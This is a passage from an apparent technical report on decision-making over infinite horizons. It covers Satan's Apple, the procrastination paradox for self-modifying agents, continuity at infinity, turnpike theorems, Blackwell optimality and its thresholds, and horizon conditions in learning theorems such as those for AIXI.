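Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish two versions of Eve's problem. If she chooses all her pieces at once, the argument for taking everything is invalid. Taking piece 1 is better than refusing it, whatever else she takes, but it doesn't follow that she must choose a combination that includes piece 1. The inference works when there are finitely many combinations, because one of them must be best, and the best one can't leave out a piece that would improve it. With infinitely many combinations, there may be no best one.

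If Eve decides piece by piece and is certain that no choice influences later ones, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the general pattern discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in a series is better than the last, but the choice they converge to has a much lower utility than the limit of their utilities. They compare this to intransitive preferences. Eve prefers one piece to none, two pieces to one, and so on, but she prefers none to all of them. Someone could exploit her by charging a small fee for each improvement, even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

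### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put something off forever when it has nothing to gain from waiting. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that can rewrite their own code and so need reasons to trust their future selves. They imagine an agent whose goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

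The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found a good argument that waiting is still safe. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

Here a best policy exists, which is to press the button at once. The agent goes wrong because it trusts its successor too much. To formalize the argument, Fallenstein and Soares give the agent a default action, pressing, and let it choose another action only if it can prove that the other action is at least as good. They then add an axiom that whatever the successor can prove in the same formal theory is true. With this axiom, the agent can turn the argument for waiting into a formal proof.

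Löb's theorem explains the problem. If a theory proves "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. A theory that proves this conditional for every statement therefore proves every statement, including that waiting is harmless.

Without the axiom, an agent that reasons in standard set theory can't complete the proof, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve harmless changes to its own code, because approving them requires the same trust in its successor.

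One way to avoid the problem is to use a ladder of theories, in which $T_7$ trusts $T_6$, $T_6$ trusts $T_5$, and so on down to $T_0$, which trusts none of them. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can put off pressing the button at most seven times. This amounts to a fixed lifetime, because an agent using $T_0$ has to act without relying on a successor, just as backward induction starts from a last decision. Fallenstein and Soares find the ladder unsatisfying because the agent can justify only seven rewrites.

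The problem returns when the sequence of theories has no last member. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem about infinite series of theories that extend ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can include the statement that the agent presses the button at some step, even though the agent doesn't press it at any ordinary step.

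Fallenstein and Soares get further by restricting the trust between theories to claims of the form "this holds at every step", where a program can check each step. There is an infinite series of sound theories in which each proves that the next is sound for such claims. "The agent will press the button eventually" doesn't have this form, because no finite wait can refute it.

A comparison of two discounted utilities can take this form. If each step's utility is between 0 and 1, the weight remaining after step $T$ limits how much the rest of the future can add. The agent can therefore restate a claim about an infinite sum as a sequence of claims about finite sums, and justify an unlimited number of rewrites. Discounting also makes pressing the button now strictly better than pressing it later, so a sound theory can't prove that waiting is just as good.

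Fallenstein and Soares say that almost the same paradox arises in a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs.

### Continuity at infinity

Continuity at infinity rules out bad limit policies. Let $\delta_N$ be the largest possible difference in utility between two histories that agree for the first $N$ steps. Utility is continuous at infinity if $\delta_N$ goes to 0 as $N$ grows, so events that happen late enough can change utility only by an arbitrarily small amount.

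*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* states the condition for each history separately. As we fix more of the history, the utilities of the best and worst continuations must both approach the utility of the history itself. With finitely many actions and percepts, the two versions are equivalent.

Under this condition an optimal policy exists, as Lattimore and Hutter proved for discounted rewards. The argument runs as follows:

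1. Take a series of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ whose values approach $V^*$, the least upper bound on the value of any policy.
2. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Keep those and discard the rest. There are also finitely many ways to act at the second step (one action for each history so far), so infinitely many of the remaining policies agree there too. Repeat this for every step.
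3. The shared choices define a policy $\pi^*$. For every $N$, infinitely many of the original policies agree with $\pi^*$ for the first $N$ steps.
4. Policies that agree for $N$ steps produce the same probabilities for the first $N$ steps, so their values differ by at most $\delta_N$. The value of $\pi^*$ is therefore at least $V^*-\delta_N$ for every $N$, which makes it equal to $V^*$.

If $\pi_m$ is an optimal policy for a lifetime of $m$, the values of these policies also approach $V^*$, because ignoring everything after step $m$ lowers the value by at most $2\delta_m$. So under continuity at infinity, every limit of finite-horizon optimal policies is optimal for the infinite problem. The optimal first action may still keep changing as $m$ grows, but any first action that recurs for infinitely many $m$ is optimal for the infinite problem.

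With the one-off reward, the last step of the proof fails. The policies "claim at step 1,000" and "never claim" agree for the first 999 steps, but their utilities are 0.999 and 0. Postponing the claim makes the policies agree for longer but doesn't bring their utilities any closer.

The proof also needs finitely many actions. If an agent can name any positive whole number $n$ and receive $1-1/n$, it has no best choice even in a one-step problem.

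Discounted utility is continuous at infinity if the weights have a finite sum and each step's utility lies between 0 and 1. The utilities of two histories that agree for the first $N$ steps then differ by at most $\Gamma_{N+1}$, the total weight of the remaining steps, which goes to 0 as $N$ grows. With the quadratic weights $1/(i(i+1))$, for example, events after step 999 can change utility by at most 0.001.

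Discounting may not prevent endless waiting if the utility of each step is unbounded. Suppose EverBetter Wine improves by 10% a year and the drinker discounts with $\gamma=0.95$ a year. Each year of waiting multiplies the present value of the wine by $1.1\times0.95=1.045$, so the drinker still waits forever. The usual restriction to finitely many percepts excludes this case when the reward is part of the percept.

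### Goals that depend on the whole future

Continuity fails most completely when utility depends on a tail event, which is one that changing a finite number of steps can neither bring about nor prevent. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of Fred, who says "0" or "1" on each of an endless series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Two histories can be identical for the first million occasions and still differ in utility by the whole value of the prize.

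An optimal policy exists, since Fred can always say "1". But he is indifferent on every occasion, because no single answer affects the prize. He could say "0" every time and never make a choice that looks worse than the alternative. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start to say "1", failing to do so was irrational, but otherwise none of his choices was irrational.

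In Satan's Apple, the agent prefers more apple, but the outcome also depends on a tail event, whether it takes infinitely many pieces, and no optimal policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that optimal policies for bringing about tail events are often undefined, and focuses on preferences about what happens at finite times.

Some goals about the whole future are safe even though they are discontinuous. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers suggest avoiding the horizon problem by giving an agent something to avoid forever instead of something to gain. Their example is an insurance company that starts with capital of 1 and receives premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims arrive every 2 units of time on average and have an average size of 0.2. The company has about a 96% chance of never going bankrupt,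 and this probability is a well-defined score that needs no last step.

"Never go bankrupt" isn't continuous at infinity, since a company that has survived for a million years can fail in the next one. But late events can only lower this utility. With finitely many actions and percepts, that is enough to make the limit policy optimal:

- For any policy, the chance of surviving $N$ steps is at least the chance of surviving forever.
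- The policy with the best chance of surviving $m$ steps therefore survives the first $N\le m$ steps with at least the probability that any rival survives forever.
- The limit policy agrees with such policies for the first $N$ steps, so it does at least as well there. This holds for every $N$.

In the wine, apple and button examples, the jump in utility is in the opposite direction. A history in which the agent waits (or takes) forever is worth far less than histories that match it for a very long time.

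The drawback of an agent that cares only about survival is that it is indifferent between equally safe policies. Zimmermann and colleagues propose negative goals as a complement to positive ones. But once we add a positive goal with no deadline, the agent can again have a reason to postpone it.

### Settling for almost the best

If utility is bounded but no best policy exists, the agent can choose an ε-optimal policy, one whose utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the least upper bound. Such a policy exists for every $\varepsilon>0$, because otherwise a smaller number would also be an upper bound. With the one-off reward and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent can claim the reward at step 100 or later. In the lazy agent's environment, repeatedly working 99 days and then resting 9,801 gives a long-run average of 0.99.

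$\varepsilon$ limits how much utility the agent might give up, while a last step $m$ chosen for convenience doesn't. An agent with $\varepsilon=0.01$ loses at most 0.01 in any environment, whereas one with a badly chosen $m$ can lose almost everything. One can still object that $\varepsilon$ is as arbitrary as $m$, and in the one-off problem choosing $\varepsilon=0.01$ does amount to choosing a date.

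A more practical objection is that an agent can follow the rule and still wait forever. At step 100, claiming now and claiming at step 101 are both within 0.01 of the best attainable value. If the agent chooses again at every step, it can always pick the later date. To avoid this, it has to either choose a policy once and follow it, or claim as soon as waiting could gain it no more than $\varepsilon$.

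If utility is unbounded, there is no least upper bound for the agent to approach. Meacham proposes that the agent may then choose any act worth at least $10^n$ units, for some large $n$. This rule lets the agent choose, but it gives no reason to prefer $n=6$ to $n=7$. Arntzenius and colleagues would only rank the options, without saying what the agent should do. On this view, someone who asks God for two more years of life acts better than someone who asks for one, but no request is the right one.

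### Binding commitments

Eve could also avoid disaster by binding herself irrevocably to a plan such as "take the first million pieces and no more". An ordinary resolution isn't enough, because after a million pieces she has just as good a reason as before to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues stress that Eve needs this ability even though her values never change. Ulysses, by contrast, had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his values.

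Binding doesn't tell Eve which plan to choose, because she is back in the version where she picks all her pieces at once, and there is still no best number to take. Binding also has to be perfect to work. Suppose that after binding herself to stop, she still has a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others. With infinitely many offers, she accepts infinitely many with probability 1. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier.

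They also use binding to defend standard decision theory. On their view, Eve's loss is a penalty for being unable to bind herself, and she hasn't been irrational. To support this, they replace her with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so the best advice is to take piece 37. No adviser makes a mistake, and God still expels Eve. (An evidential decision theorist could disagree, since if the advisers are alike, refusing one piece is evidence that the others will refuse theirs.)

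This defence relies on the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle. He argues that it would have surprising effects elsewhere, for instance on the complaint that causal decision theorists end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

He also says that binding could mean either an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan or the willpower to carry the plan out. Only the extra option helps Eve. If she does what standard decision theory recommends at every step, she can't also carry out a plan that violates it.

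### Overtaking

The remaining remedy keeps the undiscounted totals and compares them as they grow. Let $R_m(\pi)$ be the expected total that policy $\pi$ has collected by step $m$. Policy $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ by the overtaking criterion if

$$\liminf_{m\to\infty}\big[R_m(\pi)-R_m(\pi')\big]\ge 0,$$

which means that $\pi$ doesn't keep falling behind $\pi'$ by more than some fixed amount. This ranks two units per step above one, although both totals are infinite. It also ranks acting well from the start above wasting a million steps, although both have the same average.

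Some pairs of policies remain unranked. If one policy earns 1, 0, 0, 1 over and over and another earns 0, 1, 1, 0, each is ahead by one unit infinitely often. Averaging the difference over time gives 0 and makes this pair a tie, but the average can fail to converge for other pairs.

A more serious objection is that there may be no best policy by this criterion. With the wine, every date for opening the bottle is worse than some later one. The lazy agent has the same problem, even though some of its policies reach the highest possible average. Under the policy described earlier, it works one day and rests one, works two and rests four, works three and rests nine, and so on. It could instead merge the first two rounds, working three days and resting nine, and then continue as before.

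Both versions have collected 5 units by day 8. By day 12, the merged version has 9 and the original has 6. From then on, the merged version follows the original schedule four days late, but with four extra units. Its total is therefore never lower than the original's, and it is higher whenever the original has included a working day in the last four. The agent can then merge the next round as well, and the same argument applies to any policy that keeps alternating between work and rest, so an agent that merges forever is back to working every day.

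The criterion still rules out the limit policy, because any policy that ever takes a holiday beats one that never does. But it can't select a best policy here.

Hutter considers a related measure, the differential gain, which compares an agent's total with what it would have collected by earning its long-run average at every step. It is well defined in Markov decision processes with a single group of states that the agent keeps returning to. In more general environments, he notes, it may not converge, so the original problem remains. For a lazy agent with an average of 1, the differential gain is minus the number of days it has worked. That number grows without limit under every such policy, so the differential gain goes to minus infinity for all of them and doesn't distinguish between them.

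## When a long finite horizon gives the same policy as an infinite one

The lazy agent's environment has infinitely many states, because the holiday the agent has earned depends on how many days it has worked, and that number has no upper limit. A long fixed lifetime is a much safer substitute for an infinite one in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. If the agent also discounts geometrically, then its best action far enough from the last step is also optimal with no last step. Without discounting, this can fail, although the agent often loses little reward when it does.

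### The turnpike theorem

As before, let $V_n(s)$ be the greatest expected discounted utility that the agent can still collect from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. Let $V_\infty(s)$ be the same quantity with no last step. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally forever after is worth

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\infty(s'),$$

and $a$ is optimal for the infinite horizon if $Q(s,a)=V_\infty(s)$.

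The turnpike theorem states that for every finite Markov decision process and every discount factor $\gamma<1$ there is a number $K$ with the following property. With more than $K$ steps left, every action that is optimal for the finite horizon is also optimal for the infinite one. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof:

1. **The values converge.** Suppose $V_n$ differs from $V_\infty$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. One more round of backward induction multiplies future values by $\gamma$, so $V_{n+1}$ differs from $V_\infty$ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The error therefore shrinks to zero.
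2. **Suboptimal actions fall short by a fixed gap.** If $a$ is suboptimal in state $s$, then $Q(s,a)$ is below $V_\infty(s)$. There are finitely many states and actions, so the smallest such shortfall is some number $\Delta>0$.
3. **A small enough error can't close the gap.** With $n+1$ steps left, the agent uses $V_n$ in place of $V_\infty$ to work out what each action is worth. If the error in $V_n$ is below $\Delta/2$, a suboptimal action looks worth less than $V_\infty(s)-\Delta/2$ and an optimal one looks worth more than that. So no suboptimal action can win.

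The name comes from economics. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes a classical version without discounting, in which the best path over a long period approaches an ideal steady level, stays near it most of the time and leaves it only towards the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip joins the turnpike (a toll motorway) even if neither the start nor the destination is on it.

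In the take-or-invest example, $K=2$, since the agent invests whenever it has three or more steps left. With an infinite horizon, being in state B is worth 20, investing is worth 18 and taking one unit first is worth 17.2, so $\Delta=0.8$. The value of B with $n$ steps left is $20(1-0.9^n)$, which first comes within 0.4 of 20 at $n=38$. The proof therefore guarantees that the agent invests when it has more than 38 steps left, but it doesn't cover the cases with 3 to 38 steps left.

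The guarantee is so conservative because it allows for errors that favour one action over the other. In the example, with $n\ge4$ steps left, the cut-off lowers the value of each action by exactly $20\times0.9^n$, so the difference between them stays at 0.8.

The theorem also holds if the agent receives a final reward that depends on the state it ends in. This reward can change $K$ but not which actions are optimal far from the end. Suppose the agent gets 10 units for ending in state A, one step after its last ordinary reward. It now needs at least nine steps to make investing worthwhile, so $K$ rises from 2 to 8. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it still invests at once.

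If an agent with a moving horizon discounts inside its window and the window is longer than $K$, it always plans as if more than $K$ steps remain, so it acts optimally forever. This is why the agent with a three-step window lost nothing by changing its plan in that example.

$K$ can be very sensitive to the discount factor. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that $K$ is finite for each discount factor but, in almost all finite Markov decision processes, goes to infinity near certain "taboo" values. In the take-or-invest problem the taboo value is one half. Investing at once is worth $2\gamma-1$ more than taking one unit first, so with an infinite horizon the agent should invest if $\gamma>\frac12$. With $n$ steps left it invests only if $2\gamma-1>\gamma^n$, which gives $K=5$ for $\gamma=0.51$, $K=8$ for $\gamma=0.501$ and $K=12$ for $\gamma=0.5001$. At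 exactly one half, both actions are optimal for the infinite horizon and $K$ drops to 0.

### How much a cut-off can cost

We usually can't work out $\Delta$ without first solving the infinite problem. A simpler guarantee needs only the discount factor and the largest possible reward. Suppose each step's utility is between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and the agent counts only the first $T$ steps. The rewards it ignores are worth at most

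$$\gamma^{T}r_{\max}+\gamma^{T+1}r_{\max}+\ldots=\frac{\gamma^{T}r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A policy that is best for $T$ steps collects at least as much in those steps as any other policy. So this is also the most that the agent can lose over an infinite future, whatever it does after step $T$. (If utility can be as low as $-r_{\max}$, the bound doubles.)

The table gives the number of steps that the agent has to plan for when $r_{\max}=1$.

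| $\gamma$ | Greatest possible total | Steps for a loss of at most 1% of that total | Steps for a loss of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 90 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

The bound doesn't depend on states, so it also applies when the environment responds to the whole history. But it limits only the loss, and doesn't guarantee that the agent chooses the best action. If two actions differ in value by 0.001, an agent that plans for 66 steps with $\gamma=0.9$ may choose the worse one.

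For short horizons the bound is weak, and the actual loss can also be large. In the take-or-invest example with $T=2$, the bound is 16.2. An agent that plans for two steps takes one unit at each step, and if it then keeps taking forever, it gets 10 instead of 18.

### Without a discount

If $\gamma=1$, another round of backward induction no longer shrinks the error. The values $V_n$ typically grow without limit, but the amount they grow by in each round may converge.

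Piunovskiy considers $V_{n+1}(s)-V_n(s)$, the value of one extra step to an agent in state $s$ with $n$ steps left. He proves that if the largest and smallest of these values across the states get ever closer together as $n$ grows, there is a number $K$ such that, with more than $K$ steps left, every optimal decision rule (a choice of action for each state) is average optimal. An agent that uses such a rule forever gets the highest possible long-run average reward.

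The proof again compares an error with a gap. If a rule is optimal with $n+1$ steps left, its long-run average reward and the best possible average both lie between the smallest and largest value of an extra step. Once the difference between these bounds is less than the smallest amount by which any inferior rule falls short of the best average, the rule must achieve that average.

Without discounting, the take-or-invest example meets the condition, because an extra step is worth 2 in either state once the agent has at least two steps left. More generally, the condition holds if the best long-run average is the same from every starting state and no average-optimal rule traps the agent in a regular cycle, such as one that returns to a state only after an even number of steps. Schweitzer and Federgruen's *The asymptotic behavior of undiscounted value iteration in Markov decision problems* gives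 necessary and sufficient conditions for the closely related property that $V_n(s)$ minus $n$ times the long-run average has a finite limit.

In the following example, constructed for this report, payments follow a regular cycle. The agent chooses once, at the start, between actions $x$ and $y$. Action $x$ pays nothing immediately and then leads to payments of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Action $y$ pays 1 immediately and then leads to payments of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on.

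| Steps after the choice | Total for $x$ | Total for $y$ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $x$ |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | $y$ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | $x$ |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | $y$ |

Action $x$ is better by 1 if the number of later steps is odd, and $y$ is better by 1 if it is even, so the best first action keeps alternating as the horizon grows. Piunovskiy's condition fails because each extra step is worth 2 on one path and 0 on the other.

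In this failure, the agent is never more than one unit behind, whichever action it picks, and both actions have a long-run average of 1. The lazy agent's limit policy, by contrast, falls behind by an amount that grows without limit.

With any discount factor below 1, $y$ is better by $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The discount can be read as a constant chance of stopping at each step. The number of steps after the choice has probability $1/(1+\gamma)$ of being even and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of being odd, so $y$ is slightly more likely to win. The turnpike theorem applies again, but $K$ grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It is 28 for $\gamma=0.9$, 526 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 7,596 for $\gamma=0.999$.

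Even with a discount, the finite-horizon action may never settle. Suppose we change the example so that $y$ pays $2\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ at once (about 0.947 for $\gamma=0.9$) instead of 1. The finite-horizon agent's choice still keeps switching as the horizon grows, but this doesn't contradict the turnpike theorem, because both actions are now optimal for the infinite horizon. Piunovskiy points out that with ties of this kind, there may be no single action that is optimal for all long horizons.

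He also constructs a case in which copying the finite-horizon rule does lasting damage. An agent has a budget and can keep acting until the budget falls below zero. With one choice of numbers that his example allows, a steady action earns 2 and uses 2 units of budget, while a risky action earns 2.2 and uses either 2 or 3 units with equal probability. The agent should take the risky action at every odd budget, however large, even though the steady action earns 1 per unit of budget and the risky one only 0.88.

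This happens because the steady action keeps an odd budget odd, so the agent eventually reaches a budget of 1, makes its last move and wastes a unit. Since it is likely to waste a unit anyway, it loses little by using up a third one, and the extra reward of 0.2 makes up for that loss. The advantage of the risky action is 0.2 for a budget of 3, 0.1 for a budget of 5 and 0.05 for a budget of 7, and it never reaches zero.

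An agent that ignored this and took the steady action at every odd budget above 1 would lose less than 0.4 units in total. The larger loss comes from using the finite solution as a permanent rule. Piunovskiy groups the budgets into blocks of three and treats each block as one step of an undiscounted process. The best policy then alternates between two rules from one block to the next. Alternating forever is average optimal, but neither rule is average optimal on its own.

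### Blackwell optimality

In the alternating-payment example, the optimal choice depends on the length of a finite lifetime, while discounting gives a definite answer. But any particular discount factor introduces its own time scale. In 1962, the statistician David Blackwell proposed a criterion that avoids this. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Choosing $y$ is Blackwell optimal, and so is investing in the take-or-invest example, where it is optimal for every $\gamma$ from one half upward.

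Every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarize the proof:

- The values of a stationary policy solve a system of linear equations in which $\gamma$ appears in the coefficients. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$.
- The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio. It is either zero for every $\gamma$ or zero for only finitely many.
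- There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and finitely many states, so there is a last point below 1 at which any two values cross. Beyond it the ranking never changes, and a policy that is optimal for one such $\gamma$ is optimal for all of them.

Blackwell-optimal policies are also average optimal, but the reverse doesn't hold, because the average ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. Arthur Veinott's work in the 1960s filled in the steps between the two criteria. Write $\gamma=1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is an interest rate. For small $\rho$, the value of a stationary policy is

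$$\frac{g}{\rho}+h_0+h_1\rho+h_2\rho^2+\ldots,$$

where $g$ is its long-run average. We can compare policies first by $g$, then by $h_0$ if they tie, then by $h_1$, and so on. With $n$ states, two policies that tie all the way to $h_{n-2}$ tie forever, so a policy that wins this comparison is Blackwell optimal.

The alternating-payment example needs all of these comparisons. It has three states: the start, the state that pays 2 and the state that pays 0. Both actions have $g=1$ and the same $h_0$, because each action's total payment is ahead by one unit half the time. Their values differ by $\rho/(2+\rho)$, or about $\rho/2$ when $\rho$ is small, so the choice between them depends on $h_1$.

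### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is one half in the take-or-invest example. If we know an upper bound on the threshold, we can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with $\gamma$ above that bound.

If we again read the discount as a constant chance of stopping, the agent's expected lifetime is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Above the threshold, extending this lifetime does not change the best policy.

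That can be very long. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, construct a family of hard cases, and one of them works like a game of coin tosses. The agent can do nothing, or pay one unit to start a series of tosses. Any tails sends it back to the start, but ten heads in a row give it one unit at every later step, forever. This takes 11 states. Playing is worthwhile only if

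$$\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac1{1024}>1,$$

which requires an expected lifetime of about 1,034 steps. If the agent needs 20 heads in a row, the process has 21 states and the required lifetime is more than a million steps. Each additional state roughly doubles it.

General bounds assume that all rewards are whole numbers, and they depend on the number of states $n$, the size $W$ of the largest reward, and a common denominator $M$ for the transition probabilities. Some restriction like this is necessary. If state B in the take-or-invest example gave a reward of 1.001 instead of 2, the threshold would be about 0.999, and we could bring it as close to 1 as we liked by making B's advantage smaller.

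Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound covers Markov decision processes. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the bound and extended it to games in which two opponents each control some of the states. A Markov decision process is such a game with one player. Allamigeon and colleagues lowered the bound again in October 2026. In the table, $c$ is a positive constant that differs from row to row.

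| Source | Class of problem | $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | Markov decision processes | at most exponential in $n^2$ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | two-player games, including Markov decision processes | at most exponential in $n$ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | the same | at most $1+4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}$ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | hard cases involving chance | at least $1+(2W-1)M^{n-1}$ |
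| Allamigeon and colleagues | games without chance, fixed $W$ | at most of order $e^{c\sqrt n\log n}$ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | hard cases without chance | more than $W e^{c(n\log n)^{1/3}}$ for infinitely many $n$ |

For ten states, fair coin tosses ($M=2$) and rewards of at most 1, the 2025 bound on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about $4.7\times10^{15}$ and the 2026 bound is about 946,000. The hard case shows that no bound below 513 is possible, so the 2026 bound may be more than a thousand times the true worst case.

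Gaubert and colleagues also derived some bounds from a number theory theorem whose published statement omits a necessary condition. Allamigeon and colleagues corrected these bounds. The corrected bounds help in some problems without chance, but they are always weaker than the bound in the table when chance is involved.

If the problem is deterministic and we only need an average-optimal policy, a much smaller discount factor is enough. By Allamigeon and colleagues' bound, $1/(1-\gamma)$ only has to exceed $1+4W\binom{n+1}{3}$, which is 661 for $n=10$ states and rewards of at most $W=1$.

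A Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time even when the threshold is exponentially close to 1, because the number of digits needed to write down a suitable $\gamma$ grows only polynomially and linear programming can handle such numbers in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain polynomial-time algorithms this way. However, methods whose running time grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, such as repeated rounds of backward induction, become impractical.

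### A policy that ignores the date

With geometric discounting, an infinite-horizon problem has a stationary optimal policy. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, call the infinite problem "easier" for this reason and suggest using it to approximate problems with a large but finite horizon.

An optimal policy can be stationary because the agent faces the same problem each time it reaches a given state. The possible futures have the same probabilities, and the discount weights on their rewards differ only by a common factor. Suppose the agent chooses an action with $Q(s,a)=V_\infty(s)$ in every state. If it does this for $T$ steps and then acts optimally, it gets the full value $V_\infty$. By the truncation bound, doing this forever loses at most $\gamma^Tr_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ compared with that. The bound holds for every $T$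 and goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the loss is zero.

The same bound limits how much discounted reward an agent with a last step can lose by using the stationary policy. With $\gamma=0.95$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a lifetime of 100 steps, the agent loses at most 0.12 units by ignoring how many steps remain.

This convenience depends on the geometric discount as well as the infinite horizon. If the agent in the take-or-invest example uses the quadratic weights $1/(i(i+1))$, it should take one unit at step 1, is indifferent at step 2, and should invest from step 3 onward if it is still in state A. Its best action depends on the step even though there is no last step. The fixed-lifetime agent does the reverse, investing early and taking late.

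The result also depends on the agent maximizing expected reward. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, give a counterexample with a single state. At each step, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives half that number as its reward, with $\gamma=\frac12$. If its choices are $a_0,a_1,a_2,\ldots$, its total is

$$\frac{a_0}2+\frac{a_1}4+\frac{a_2}8+\ldots,$$

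so the choices are the binary digits of the total. The agent's goal is to maximize the probability that the total is exactly $\sqrt2/2\approx0.7071$. It can succeed for certain by choosing the binary digits of that number, which begin 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. These digits never settle into a repeating pattern, because the number is irrational. A stationary policy that always makes the same choice gets a total of 0 or 1, and one that tosses the same coin at every step hits the target with probability zero.

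After any finite number of steps the total is rational, so it can't equal $\sqrt2/2$. All policies are therefore equally bad for any finite lifetime, so a finite horizon can't help choose between them here.

Bäuerle and colleagues show that an optimal policy exists, and that any limit of optimal finite-horizon policies is also optimal, if changing the distribution of the total changes the agent's score by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. (This distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) But the optimal policy still needn't be stationary. For example, if the agent's goal is to minimize the expected distance between its total and $\sqrt2/2$, the condition holds and the best policy is the same non-repeating sequence of digits.

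The agent can recover a stationary policy by remembering more. In this example, it can keep track of a number $z$, which starts at $\sqrt2/2$. At each step it chooses 1 if $z$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise, then replaces $z$ with $2z$ minus its choice. The rule never changes, but the agent has infinitely many possible states instead of one.

Bäuerle and Glauner use a similar method for agents that care about risk, such as the average cost in the worst 5% of cases. They first turn the problem into minimizing the expected value of a function of the total cost. They then add the cost so far and the current discount weight to the state, and prove that this problem has a stationary optimal policy. However, the discount weight after $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$, which determines $t$, so a policy that is stationary in this larger state can still prescribe different actions at different times.

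## What theorems about long-run learning require of the horizon

An agent that starts without knowing its environment makes mistakes while it learns, but it may eventually do as well as an agent that knew the environment all along. An agent that stops at step $m$ has no long run in which to catch up, so theorems about learning in the limit need another kind of horizon. These theorems differ in how fast they allow the effective horizon to grow, and some of their requirements conflict.

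### An agent that stops has no long run

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each step. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a 10% probability to the first possibility. Compared with pulling A, testing B loses 0.6 once if B gives 0, but gains 0.4 on that step and every later one if B gives 1. An agent with a lifetime of 13 steps never tests B, while one with a lifetime of 14 tests it immediately.

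If B in fact pays 1, the average reward is 0.6 for lifetimes up to 13 and 1 for longer ones. The average reaches the best possible value as the lifetime $m$ grows, but no single agent improves, because each lifetime belongs to a different agent with its own policy from the first step.

A Bayesian agent, such as AIXI, gives every environment in some class a starting weight and maximizes the weighted average of its expected rewards. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) proved that if some series of policies, one for each lifetime, approaches the best possible average reward in every environment in the class as the lifetime grows, then the Bayesian agents for those lifetimes do too.

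To see why, suppose a rival policy falls short of the best average by at most 0.0001 in every environment, and the Bayesian agent gives the true environment a weight of 1%. The Bayesian agent's policy minimizes the weighted shortfall over the class, so its weighted shortfall is also at most 0.0001. This total includes 1% of the agent's shortfall in the true environment, so that shortfall is at most 0.01.

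But this theorem, too, is about a series of agents. Hutter points out that no such theorem could describe a single agent with a fixed $m$ as its current step $k$ goes to infinity, because $k$ never exceeds $m$. He also warns that moving the last step further away as the agent ages, for example to $k^2$, can lead to very poor performance. In the one-off reward problem, such an agent keeps waiting, as an agent with a moving window does.

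He therefore replaced $m$ with discount weights that have a finite sum, and divided the value by the sum of the remaining weights. Without this division, the value of the future would shrink to zero under every policy, so every agent's value would trivially converge to the optimal value.

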